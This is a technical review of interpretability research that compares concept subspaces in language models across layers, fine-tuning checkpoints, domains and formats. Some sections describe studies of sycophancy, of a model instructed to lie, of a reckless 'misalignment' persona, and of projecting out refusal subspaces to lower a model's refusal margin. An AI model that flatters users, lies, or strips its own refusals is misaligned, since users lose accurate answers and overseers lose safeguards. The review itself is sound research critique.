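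High overlap also needs a control, because layers share high-variance directions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pooled activations from all layers of each of six models, scaled them to equal length and computed 30 principal components. These accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance, although the models have around 5,000 dimensions. Some of that variance comes from differences between the layers' average activations, so the figure for a single layer could be lower. Even so, comparison with uniformly random subspaces is probably too weak a control here, as it is within a layer.

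Some studies compare whole layers instead of concepts. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) measures the geodesic distance between the leading principal components of neighbouring layers, and uses triples of layers to test whether the path through the Grassmannian bends. It uses the same rank k for every layer, set to the number of components that explain 95% of the variance at the final layer. The largest possible distance is (π/2)√k, so distances from models with different ranks are comparable only after dividing by √k. This distance could be large or small regardless of how far the subspace of a low-variance concept rotates.

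### Frequently active features in Gemma 2 2B

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compares subspaces between every pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B. Each layer's subspace is the span of its dense latents, the sparse-autoencoder latents that are active on more than 20% of tokens, far more often than most. The dense latents that the researchers could interpret track properties such as a token's position in the sentence, whether it is a noun, verb or other content word, and the first letter of the next token, so each subspace combines many concepts.

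The median principal angles fall into three groups:

- Layers 0 to 4 have low angles with each other.
- Layers 10 to 22 also have low angles with each other, but their subspace differs from the early one.
- The last few layers have large angles with everything before them.

The researchers link the late change to latents that promote words beginning with a particular letter, and to others that regulate how certain the model's prediction is. The rise in the number of dense latents in the last two layers cannot explain the large angles, because adding directions to the larger of two subspaces never increases a principal angle between them. Many of the earlier directions must have left the dense subspace, either because the features changed direction or because they became active on fewer than 20% of tokens. The median angle is the same in both cases.

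Lowering the cutoff from 20% to 10% of tokens gives the same three groups, with less similarity overall. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance, so the added directions must match worse than the original ones. The researchers attribute the lower similarity to greater variability among moderately dense latents. They preferred the 20% cutoff because it made the pattern clearer, so the 10% result is a check that the groups do not depend on that choice.

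The control used 100 random latents per layer and gave median angles near 90°. Aubrun's distribution predicts a median of about 80° for unrelated 100-dimensional subspaces of this model's 2,304 dimensions, so the control looks like chance. But a similar result would be expected even if every feature kept its direction through the whole model, because each autoencoder has about 16,000 latents and two random draws of 100 would have fewer than one feature in common on average. The control shows that low angles are not automatic in this space, but not that rare features are less stable than dense ones. Testing that would require matching each rare latent to its counterpart at the other layer.

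The paper does not state the ranks of the dense subspaces, and it has no covariance-matched null or reliability ceiling. A ceiling would require a second autoencoder at each layer. One experiment gives indirect evidence of reliability. The researchers removed the dense subspace from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents than the original, but removing an equal number of other latents had no such effect. If the dense subspace had varied between training runs, the new autoencoder should have found dense latents outside the original's subspace.

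The median may also be fragile. Dense latents tend to come in pairs whose vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents a single line. But unless the two vectors are exactly opposite, they span a plane whose second direction depends only on the small mismatch between them. If the calculation includes both members of every pair, up to half of the directions in each subspace could come from these mismatches. The median would then fall at the boundary between these directions and the meaningful ones.

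### Kinds of sycophancy compared at each depth

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, asked whether it has several forms inside Gemma 2 9B. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to generate situations with social pressure to agree. For each of 948 situations, they gave Gemma one of three sycophantic personas, which were warm, ingratiating or conflict-avoidant, or a neutral one. At the last token of each prompt, they subtracted the neutral persona's activation from the sycophantic persona's and took the top 50 principal components of these differences. They then counted principal angles with a cosine above 0.9, which means angles below 26°. At layer 18 the results were:

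| Personas compared | Angles below 26° | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and conflict-avoidant | 17 of 50 | 0.773 |
| Warm and ingratiating | 13 of 50 | 0.745 |
| Ingratiating and conflict-avoidant | 8 of 50 | 0.678 |

The count for the warm and conflict-avoidant personas rose from 17 to 37 by layer 34, although one figure caption describes their directions as 100% shared. The ingratiating and conflict-avoidant personas were the least aligned pair at all six layers tested.

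These numbers compare two personas at one layer and then at another, so they don't measure whether either persona keeps the same subspace between layers. Both subspaces could rotate together into new directions, which would leave their overlap unchanged, or one could stay fixed while the other moved towards it, which would raise the overlap. Comparing the warm subspace at layer 18 with the warm subspace at layer 34, and doing the same for the other personas, would distinguish these cases. The same caution applies to Feucht and colleagues' arithmetic subspaces, which overlap more between tasks around layers 16 to 20, and to language subspaces, which capture translation differences less well in the middle layers.

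Jain and colleagues prefer the count of small angles to the mean cosine. They say that rotation within the subspace can lower the mean cosine when several components have similar variance. But both statistics are computed from the same principal angles, so neither depends on the basis chosen for each subspace. Similar variances can still affect both by making it arbitrary which directions are included in the top 50.

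The paper gives no chance level or split-half ceiling for these angles. Uniformly random subspaces of this size would have a mean cosine of about 0.10, far below the reported values, but a covariance-matched null could be much higher. Suppose that, once the shared situation cancels, each persona leaves only independent noise with the same covariance. Every set of differences would then also have the same covariance, and with enough data the top 50 components would coincide for all three pairs. The ordering of the pairs and the rise with depth are harder to explain by such noise, although the rise could also occur if the covariances of the activations became more similar towards the output.

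The personas remain distinct even where the subspaces overlap most. Linear probes identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards, including at layer 34. The subspaces describe the directions in which the differences vary, and two groups of activations can vary along the same directions around different averages. Removing these directions had little effect on the model's next-token predictions. At rank 32, the effect beyond that of removing random directions never exceeded 6.3% of the maximum possible.

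### A factuality direction that reverses

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied a case with one direction per condition. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. In each condition and at each layer, they took the factuality direction to be the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The cosine between the honest and lying directions started close to 1, began to fall at about layer 9 and ended close to −1. The pattern held across many of the 156 ways of telling the model to lie. It also appeared when they told the model to be sycophantic, and in a spatial task where the model had to report "left" and "right" from another person's viewpoint.

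This, too, compares two conditions at the same layer, rather than one direction across layers. It also shows that subspace scores can miss a reversal of direction. The projection overlap of two lines is the squared cosine of the angle between them, and squaring removes the sign, so the overlap would start near 1, fall to 0 and return to nearly 1. In the last layers, the honest and lying lines almost coincide, but true and false have swapped places along them.

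The reversal does not require any direction inside the model to rotate. Let t be a fixed direction for whether the statement is true, and let a be an orthogonal one for whether the model will answer "True". The researchers kept only trials in which the model followed its instructions, so truth and answer always agree in the honest condition and always disagree in the lying condition. The two factuality directions are then t + a and t − a, with cosine

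(‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²)

Early in the model, before the answer has formed, a is zero and the cosine is 1. When a is as long as t, the cosine is 0, and when it is three times as long, the cosine is −0.8. The plane spanned by t and a stays the same, so a two-dimensional comparison would show full overlap at every layer where both are present. Trials in which the model was instructed to lie but answered truthfully could test this account, because they separate the answer from the instruction.

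Yang and colleagues ran a causal experiment whose results are compatible with this explanation. In honest runs, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with the same heads' average outputs from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers reproduced most of the lying behaviour, and the rotation grew too. Replacing random heads had almost no effect. The team concludes that rotation and lying have a common cause, and does not claim that one produces the other. Heads that add the reversed answer to the residual stream would be such a cause.

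Each concept is represented by a single direction (rank 1), estimated as a difference of averages. The paper reports no split-half reliability for these directions, but noise is unlikely to produce cosines near 1 or −1 between vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Values near 0 are harder to interpret on their own, since noise would also produce them.

### Before and after further training

Checkpoints from one training run can be compared too, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and each neuron keeps its position. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) used projection overlap to compare two ways of changing a model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the researchers treat as a form of reward-based training, trains it to favour one response over another. The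 researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of two behaviours, sycophancy and getting stuck repeating text.

The subspaces in this study lie among MLP neurons, not in the residual stream. For each checkpoint, a sparse logistic regression selected the neurons that predicted the behaviour, and PCA on those neurons gave the subspace. The table shows each subspace's overlap with the original model's subspace and how strongly the trained model showed the behaviour.

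| Training | Repetition: overlap | Repetition: rate | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT for more | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| SFT for less | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| DPO for more | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| DPO for less | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| SFT, then DPO, for more | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SFT, then DPO, for less | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

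The average overlap was 0.745 after SFT (mean angle 25°) and 0.939 after DPO (mean angle 8°). Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to reshape a behaviour's geometry, whereas reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses its existing geometry.

But the DPO runs barely changed the behaviour. The models trained for more and less sycophancy scored only 0.04 apart, compared with 0.32 for SFT. The model trained for more repetition repeated itself slightly less than the one trained for less. We would expect any method that changes the model so little to change the subspace only slightly. A fairer comparison would use SFT and DPO checkpoints with equal changes in behaviour.

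The overlaps and the published chordal distances together imply ranks of 22 to 25 for repetition and 28 or 29 for sycophancy. The paper's rule of keeping 90% of the variance would give only nine for repetition and eight for sycophancy in the original model's activations. A rank of 29 does match the paper's count for sycophancy in a second set of features, which measure each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, so it is unclear which features the overlaps describe.

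With the ranks known, the DPO results for repetition look less like a rotation. If all 25 principal angles were equal, an overlap of 0.96 would give a mean angle of 11.5°, but the paper reports 3.6°. One right angle and 24 angles of zero would produce both the reported overlap and the reported mean, and two right angles match the other DPO run. A right angle appears automatically when the regression selects a neuron at one checkpoint but not at the other, because each neuron has its own axis. These scores may therefore reflect which neurons the regression selected more than how the activations are arranged.

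When two subspaces had different ranks, the researchers cut both to the smaller rank. This can make a change in variance look like a change of subspace. Suppose the original model has three components and the trained model's plane contains the first and third. The plane lies entirely inside the original subspace, but cutting that subspace to rank 2 removes the third component and leaves an overlap of 0.50. The effect is limited here. If the original repetition subspace has 25 directions, cutting it to 24 can lower the overlap by at most 0.04, and cutting it to 22 by at most 0.14. For sycophancy, the SFT and DPO comparisons both used rank 29, so a difference in the common rank does not explain the gap between them.

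Chance overlap is a bigger problem because the spaces are so small. The sycophancy subspaces lie among 92 neurons, where two random 29-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 0.32. For repetition, the paper reports 26 neurons, which conflicts with its own results. Any two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space have an overlap of at least 0.92, but the table includes lower values, which require at least 33 neurons. With 33, the chance level at rank 24 would be 0.73, higher than the 0.69 observed after SFT.

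The endpoint results do not include a reliability ceiling, but the training record for sycophancy suggests that it may be about 0.95. After six steps of DPO, the runs for more and for less sycophancy both had an overlap of 0.9498 with the original model, and they matched each other in mean angle and in the probability of a sycophantic answer. Unless one row is a copy of the other, the likely explanation is that six steps had hardly changed the model and that the method gives about 0.95 even for nearly identical models. The final DPO overlaps of 0.94 would then show almost no movement.

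A separate measurement suggests that the directions lost during SFT were not central to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues projected each trained model's activations onto the original subspace and measured how well the projections separated examples with and without the behaviour. For repetition after SFT, the original subspace achieved 94% of the separation that the trained model's own subspace did, despite overlaps of about 0.7. The figure was 81% for the run that reduced sycophancy.

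*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compares each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning by computing principal angles between the two full sets of singular vectors. For a square matrix of full rank, the singular vectors on each side span the whole space, so every principal angle is zero however much training changed the weights. For a rectangular matrix of full rank, the same is true on the side with the smaller dimension. Such a comparison is informative only if it keeps the leading singular vectors and drops the rest, and the result then depends on how many are kept.

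## Evidence across topics, tasks and formats

A language model processes medical advice, Python code and arithmetic with the same weights and the same residual stream. Researchers can therefore compare a concept's subspaces across topics, tasks or formats at a single layer, which avoids the effect of the stream's rotation with depth. Three studies from May to July 2026 found subspaces that overlap far more than random ones. Three others, from April to July, found concepts that keep a similar arrangement although their subspaces differ or cannot be compared directly. High overlap and similar arrangement are different findings, so the studies support different meanings of "shared".

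### A persona in four domains

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for directions that represent a reckless speaker in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. The model first writes a response under a neutral system prompt. It then reads that response after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless, and again after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. The response's tokens are the same both times, so any difference between the activations comes from the description. The study averages this difference over the response, stacks the averages for many pairs of readings and keeps the top four singular vectors. It repeats this separately in four domains, including code and sport, and builds control subspaces for writing style and topic in the same way. Each type of contrast uses 12 pairs of descriptions.

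The persona subspaces of different domains have an average overlap of 0.513, and the six pairs of domains range from 0.479 to 0.545. Uniformly random subspaces of rank 4 would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average, so the observed overlap is 657 times the chance level.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds. Dividing by the chance level of 4/5,120 multiplies every overlap by 1,280, so two subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal would score 320 times chance. The control subspaces also score far above chance, at 582 times for topic (an overlap of 0.455) and 1,025 times for style (0.801). Subspaces from almost any contrast between two system prompts should overlap more than uniformly random ones, just as about four in five pairs of arithmetic concepts passed Kumar and colleagues' chance test.

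On raw overlap, style is more widely shared than persona. According to the study, this is because the difference between formal and casual writing looks much the same in medicine and in code, so style subspaces agree across domains almost by definition. The study therefore tests whether the persona subspaces agree only because they contain style. For each type of contrast, it pools the domains into a rank-8 core, then compares the cores. The persona core's overlap is 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, both below the limit of 0.30 that the study set in advance.

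This containment test serves the same purpose as a matched control concept. The persona, style and topic cores don't overlap heavily, so most of the persona core must consist of directions that the other two contrasts lack. If the persona subspaces agreed across domains only because they all contained generic directions, such as those that respond to any change of system prompt, the style and topic cores should contain the same directions, and all three cores should overlap heavily.

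But 0.182 is still 116 times the chance level for rank 8, so the study describes the persona core as distinct but partly stylistic. Even with this average, the two cores could share one direction exactly. If the reckless and cautious readings varied most along that direction, far more than 18% of the persona variance would lie inside the style core.

The study also reports that persona subspaces from different domains overlap each other 2.8 times as much as persona overlaps style. The two overlaps are not directly comparable, because the first is between rank-4 subspaces from single domains and the second is between pooled cores of rank 8. Comparing persona in medicine with style in code, both at rank 4, would be a cleaner test. Contrasting a cheerful speaker with a gloomy one would show whether the persona core is specific to recklessness or concerns a speaker's character in general.

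The persona core captures between 89% (code) and 94% (sport) of each domain's subspace, but some overlap is expected because the core is derived from those same subspaces. If it keeps the eight directions that cover them best, it would capture half of each on average even if all four were orthogonal, so half is the baseline for comparison.

The persona subspaces from different domains overlap by about half, and the style core does not contain the part they share.

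### Refusal categories and side effects

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* tests whether overlap predicts what happens when someone edits a model. The test covers six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and uses the paper's rank-2 subspaces for five categories of refused requests. All five categories lead to the same decision, which could make their subspaces look alike, so the researchers first remove two decision directions. To find these, they compute the principal components of the pooled activation differences and take the two that correlate most strongly with the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of the answer "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY".

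The paper describes the overlap before this step as high and dominated by the decision. The published averages show this only for Llama 3 8B:

| Model | Average overlap before removal | Average overlap after removal | Range across pairs after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

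The averages cover the last twelve layers, and the ranges are for the eighth layer from the output. Removing the decision directions slightly raised the average in Gemma and Mistral, so those directions cannot have been the main source of overlap in these two models. The categories that overlap most differ between models. Deceptive requests and requests for sexual content are the closest pair in Gemma, at 0.69, but the most distant pair in Llama (0.41) and Mistral (0.12). Either the models organise these categories differently or the estimates are too noisy to rank them. Noise is a serious possibility because the bootstrap overlaps in Gemma and Mistral are low.

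To measure side effects, the researchers projected one category's subspace out of the activations and recorded how much the refusal margin changed for another category. Across categories and layers, the correlation between overlap and the size of this change was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral, so overlap accounts for about 18%, 3% and 5% of the variation. Each correlation uses 240 points, but these come from 20 ordered pairs of categories at 12 neighbouring layers, so they provide much less evidence than 240 independent points would. In larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, while Mistral Small 24B showed a different trend.

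The correlation also depends on how many decision directions the researchers removed. When they removed four instead of two, the average overlap in Llama 3 8B fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63, but the correlation between overlap and side effects fell from 0.43 to 0.02.

The results for Mistral 7B show why the prediction fails. The table compares sexual content with the other four categories at the eighth layer from the output. The last two columns give the drop in the refusal margin, in natural-log units.

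| Other category | Overlap with sexual content | Drop for this category after removing the sexual-content subspace | Drop for sexual content after removing this category's subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.41 | 16.74 | 0.11 |
| Against policy | 0.38 | 17.65 | 15.77 |
| Copyright | 0.32 | 16.20 | 1.61 |
| Deceptive | 0.12 | 16.64 | 0.51 |

Removing the sexual-content subspace lowers the margin by about 17 in every category, whether the overlap is 0.12 or 0.41. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on which subspace the researchers remove. Overlap is symmetric, so it cannot predict the 150-fold difference between the effect of removing the harmful-request subspace on sexual content and the effect of removing the sexual-content subspace on harmful requests.

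The method also makes it harder to predict an intervention's effects from overlap, because the researchers measure overlap after removing the decision directions, but the subspaces they project out during the intervention still contain whatever decision-related variance the first estimate picked up. Two categories can therefore have almost identical subspaces in the overlap measurement but produce very different results in the intervention. In the study's sycophancy data from Gemma 2 9B, for example, the subspaces for false claims about mathematics and about science have an overlap of 0.84. Removing the mathematics subspace made the model less sycophantic on all five topics, by 2.3 to 3.8 units. Removing the science subspace changed sycophancy by at most 0.4 units on four topics and increased it on the fifth.

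The researchers suggest that overlap matters mainly when the removed subspace lies close to the decision directions. This explanation fits Llama and Gemma better than Mistral. In Mistral, deceptive requests have the smallest angle to the decision subspace (35°), yet removing their subspace changes the margin by less than 0.6.

For refusal, the overlaps are some evidence that the subspaces partly coincide in Llama, but they support few firm conclusions about the other two models. The side effects suggest that the categories share some mechanism, though this may be only the decision to refuse.

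### Arithmetic across four tasks

Distributed alignment search avoids the mismatch, because researchers can intervene on the same subspaces whose angles they measure. Feucht and colleagues trained such subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B for questions about months, weekdays and hours, and for plain addition. In "six months after August", the input concept is August, the offset is six and the output concept is February. The researchers trained a separate subspace for each task, variable and layer at the last token of the prompt. Each task had 3,584 prompt pairs for training and 512 for testing.

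The best subspaces at layer 18 had eight dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for hours and addition. Swapping the output subspace between two prompts changed the answer as predicted in 85% of tests for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks. Swapping the input subspaces for addition worked less often, in 62% and 64% of tests, so comparisons involving them are less reliable.

The average cosine between the output subspaces of different tasks rose around layers 16 to 20 to far above the average for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, which should be about 0.05. The subspaces for the input concept and the offset also overlapped just before the layer-18 MLP.

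The random baseline is too low because Feucht and colleagues initialised each subspace inside the span of the principal components that hold at least 90% of the variance, rather than in random directions. If there were 100 such components and two tasks shared them, two random 16-dimensional subspaces of that span would have an average cosine of about 0.34 before any training. A fairer baseline would use untrained subspaces initialised in the same way.

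The rise around layer 16 is also weak evidence that separate representations merge there. The offset reaches the last token at about layer 15, and the output concept becomes available only after the layer-18 MLP. At earlier layers there is no output concept to find, so training produces largely arbitrary subspaces, which should overlap little regardless of what the tasks have in common. The decline after the peak is easier to interpret, because by then the model is converting sums into months, days and hours, and these answers should need different directions.

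Counting neurons gives stronger evidence. Each neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between this vector and each task's output subspace at layer 18. For a random vector and a 16-dimensional subspace, the cosine would be about 0.06. For addition, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, had a cosine above 0.4. The counts for hours, months and weekdays were 26, 16 and 15, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28. Switching off the 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the neurons in that MLP except these 28 left accuracy at 86%.

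These results and the successful patches between months and addition support the view that the model uses some of the same directions in both tasks. The researchers replaced everything in the combined span of the two tasks' subspaces, up to 32 dimensions, so the patches do not identify which directions those are. The natural candidates are the directions with small principal angles between the two subspaces, and patching only those would test whether the model uses them in both tasks.

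Patching also revealed a difference in labelling that principal angles would not show. When the researchers patched from weekday questions into addition prompts, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5. The model seems to process weekdays with the same mechanism as numbers, but with shifted labels.

### Hierarchies in separate subspaces

Concepts can also keep their arrangement while moving to other directions, as the numbers 1 to 9 did across tasks. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for hierarchies, such as Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia. They studied locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

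For each domain and each level of its hierarchy, they estimated a matrix W that approximates how the model gets from a child concept, such as Osaka, to its parent, Japan:

1. Record the child's activation at one layer and the activation for its parent at a later layer.
2. Compute how small changes in the child's activation would change the later one, and average the resulting matrices over eight examples to get W.
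3. Take the singular value decomposition of W. Its leading right singular vectors span the directions of the child's activation that W responds to most strongly.

The researchers kept between 128 and 256 directions, depending on the model, because this range gave the best balance between decoding and intervention. The projection overlap between these subspaces was consistently lower across domains than within one. For Llama 3.1 8B, which used 160 directions out of 4,096, the expected overlap between uniformly random subspaces is about 0.04.

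The right singular vectors describe how the model reads an activation, so they behave like probe weights. Low overlap between them therefore does not show that the differences between concept averages also lie in different directions. Noise could also lower the overlap, since each W is estimated from only eight examples. The researchers repeated the estimation with five random seeds, and comparing matrices for the same domain and level across seeds would show the highest overlap to expect given this noise.

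The intervention results are consistent with the geometry. The researchers edited the activation for a city by subtracting the direction for its country and adding the direction for another, then checked whether the model ranked the new country above the original. When they built the directions from another domain's map W, the edits worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. Decoding a concept's parent from its activation transferred much better. A map from one domain can therefore help decode another without capturing the directions that affect the model's answers there.

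Arrangements are difficult to compare across domains because their points don't match. For example, nothing in the hierarchy of organisms corresponds to Japan. Procrustes analysis needs matched points, so Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology, which doesn't. This method grows a ball around every point and records the sizes at which clusters join and loops form or fill in. A Wasserstein distance then measures how different two such records are. Most distances between two hierarchies were between 0.3 and 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchy and nouns sampled from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

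The comparison with nouns may exaggerate the similarity of the hierarchies. The researchers passed every concept vector in a hierarchy through a low-rank version of the inverse of W and scaled it to length one, but they took the noun activations directly from the model. The sizes at which balls meet depend on the scale of the points, so this difference in preparation alone could produce a large distance. Arbitrary groups of nouns, each with a made-up parent and processed in the same way as the hierarchies, would make a better control.

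Persistent homology also ignores labels, so two sets of points can have similar records even if one clusters by subtree and the other by depth. Plots of the leading principal components suggest that the hierarchies correspond more closely than this, since concepts cluster first by subtree and then separate by depth within each subtree. The study gives moderate evidence for a shared arrangement and fairly good evidence against shared use across domains.

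### Words that context moves

After the study on numbers, Hu and colleagues measured how context shifts the activations of about a thousand words in 23 models from six families. In a neutral prompt, they told the model only to think of a word. In five other prompts, they drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five contexts minus its activation in the neutral one.

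The first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in the displacements. Hu and colleagues conclude that context moves each word differently, with no single dominant direction.

Another of their measurements suggests a larger common movement. The mean squared angle between the displacements and their average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to typical angles of 38° to 50°. Roughly 40% to 60% of a displacement's squared length therefore lies along the average direction. Unrelated directions would be close to 90° from any fixed direction. The two results are compatible if the principal components exclude the average displacement, as in standard PCA.

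If a context moved every word by the same vector, the differences between words would stay the same, and so would any subspace built from them. Only the part of the shift specific to each word can rotate or stretch such a subspace. This individual part varies systematically with concreteness. In four models, concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, with rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41.

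Hu and colleagues then asked whether the displacements have the same arrangement in different models. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities between the same words and equals 1 when the tables are identical apart from scale. CKA for the words' activations was above 0.7 for most pairs of models at matching depths. For the displacements, a model's agreement with Qwen2.5-32B correlated more strongly with its score on a general knowledge test (r = 0.78) than with its size (r = 0.31).

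A prediction test gives more direct evidence. To predict a left-out word's displacement in a target model, the researchers combined the other words' displacements in that model, weighting each word by how similar its displacement was to the left-out word's in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions matched the real displacements better than chance in all three target models, while shuffling the weights made the predictions almost useless.

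This supports a common arrangement across models, but it does not show what happens to a concept's span when the context changes within one model. The same activations could be used to test that, for instance by computing the principal angles between the subspaces of a hundred words in the neutral context and in the context about feelings. The test would need a covariance-matched null, because the two sets of activations come from nearly identical prompts.

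### Reasoning in prose, code and mathematics

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) compared formats that differ from one another more than topics do. They wrote three instances of each of 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and the rules of logic, in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They recorded the last token's activation for each of the resulting 324 texts in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

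In the full activation space, distances between activations are more strongly related to format than to concept. Yuan and Su correlated these distances with whether each pair of texts shared a format, and separately with whether they shared a concept. The peak correlations were 0.43 to 0.53 for format and 0.10 to 0.20 for concept.

They then looked for directions that carry the concept in every format. They averaged each concept's activations over all formats and instances, and kept the top ten principal components of the 18 averages. Inside this subspace, the correlation for concepts was two to three times as high, rising from 0.100 to 0.317 in GPT-2 XL, and the correlation for format was close to zero. Format differences probably span many more than ten directions, as language differences did in Punglia and colleagues' work, so a small subspace could easily leave most of them out.

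The pooled subspace does not show that the formats use the same directions. Suppose the coordinates of a concept are z, and the model stores them as Az in prose and Bz in code, where the columns of A and B are orthonormal and AᵀB = 0. Every principal angle between the two subspaces is then 90°. The average over the two formats is (A + B)z/2, so the pooled subspace has the basis (A + B)/√2. Projecting either format onto it gives

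(A + B)ᵀAz/√2 = (A + B)ᵀBz/√2 = z/√2

Prose and code therefore have exactly the same coordinates in the pooled subspace, even though their own subspaces share no direction. Texts would cluster there by concept, with no separation by format. This requires only that the concepts be arranged the same way within each format.

Probes trained on a single format are better evidence that the subspaces coincide. Yuan and Su trained each probe to identify the concept in one format and tested it on another. Average accuracy across formats peaked at 33% to 60%, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In the example with orthogonal subspaces, such a probe would do no better than guessing, so the real formats must share some useful directions. But those directions may not represent reasoning. Yuan and Su generated all six versions of an instance from one specification, so the versions probably contain the same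 numbers and names, which a probe could recognise. Testing on instances that the probe had not seen in any format would rule this out.

In Llama 3.1 8B, CKA suggests that the arrangements are almost as similar across symbolic systems (0.82) as across languages (0.84). But each format has only 54 texts, and small samples inflate ordinary CKA. For independent random activations, it is about PR/(PR + n), where PR is the participation ratio and n is the number of examples. With 54 texts and a participation ratio of 50, such activations would give about 0.48. Hu and colleagues used a version that corrects for sample size, so their CKA values are not comparable with these.

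Patching separated the formats much more clearly than CKA did. Yuan and Su replaced the last token's activation in one format with the activation for the same concept in English, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| English activation patched into | Top ten tokens unchanged |
|---|---|
| Mathematical notation | 65% to 73% |
| Chinese | 27% to 50% |
| Python | 16% to 22% |

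They attribute the gap to a difference between declarative formats, which state facts, and procedural ones, which list operations. The gap could also come from how the texts end, since the model may predict similar tokens after a finished English sentence and a finished line of mathematics, but quite different ones after a Python function. The test measures whether the prediction stays the same, and the most likely next token may have little to do with the reasoning.

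The same difficulty affects the test of the ten-dimensional subspace. Replacing only those ten directions preserved 90% to 96% of the output, while replacing the whole activation preserved 44% to 56%. A patch that changed nothing would preserve all of the output, so a high score does not show that the patch transferred a concept. Yuan and Su also report that deleting the ten directions disrupts the output, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

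The subspaces also resemble each other across models, with canonical correlations above 0.79 for every pair. The strength of this evidence depends on how many examples were used to compute the correlations. If only the 18 concept averages were used, at least three of the ten correlations must equal 1, and random subspaces would have an average correlation of about 0.70. If all 324 texts were used, correlations above 0.79 would be much stronger evidence.

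So far, the study supports a common arrangement of concepts across formats and a partial overlap between the formats' subspaces, but the amount of overlap is unknown. Yuan and Su's data could be used to measure it by calculating, for each format, the share of variance in the differences between the 18 concept averages that lies inside the pooled subspace. The averages and the subspace would need to be estimated from separate instances. The share would be close to its reliability ceiling if the formats used the same ten directions, and about one sixth if they used six orthogonal subspaces with the same arrangement.
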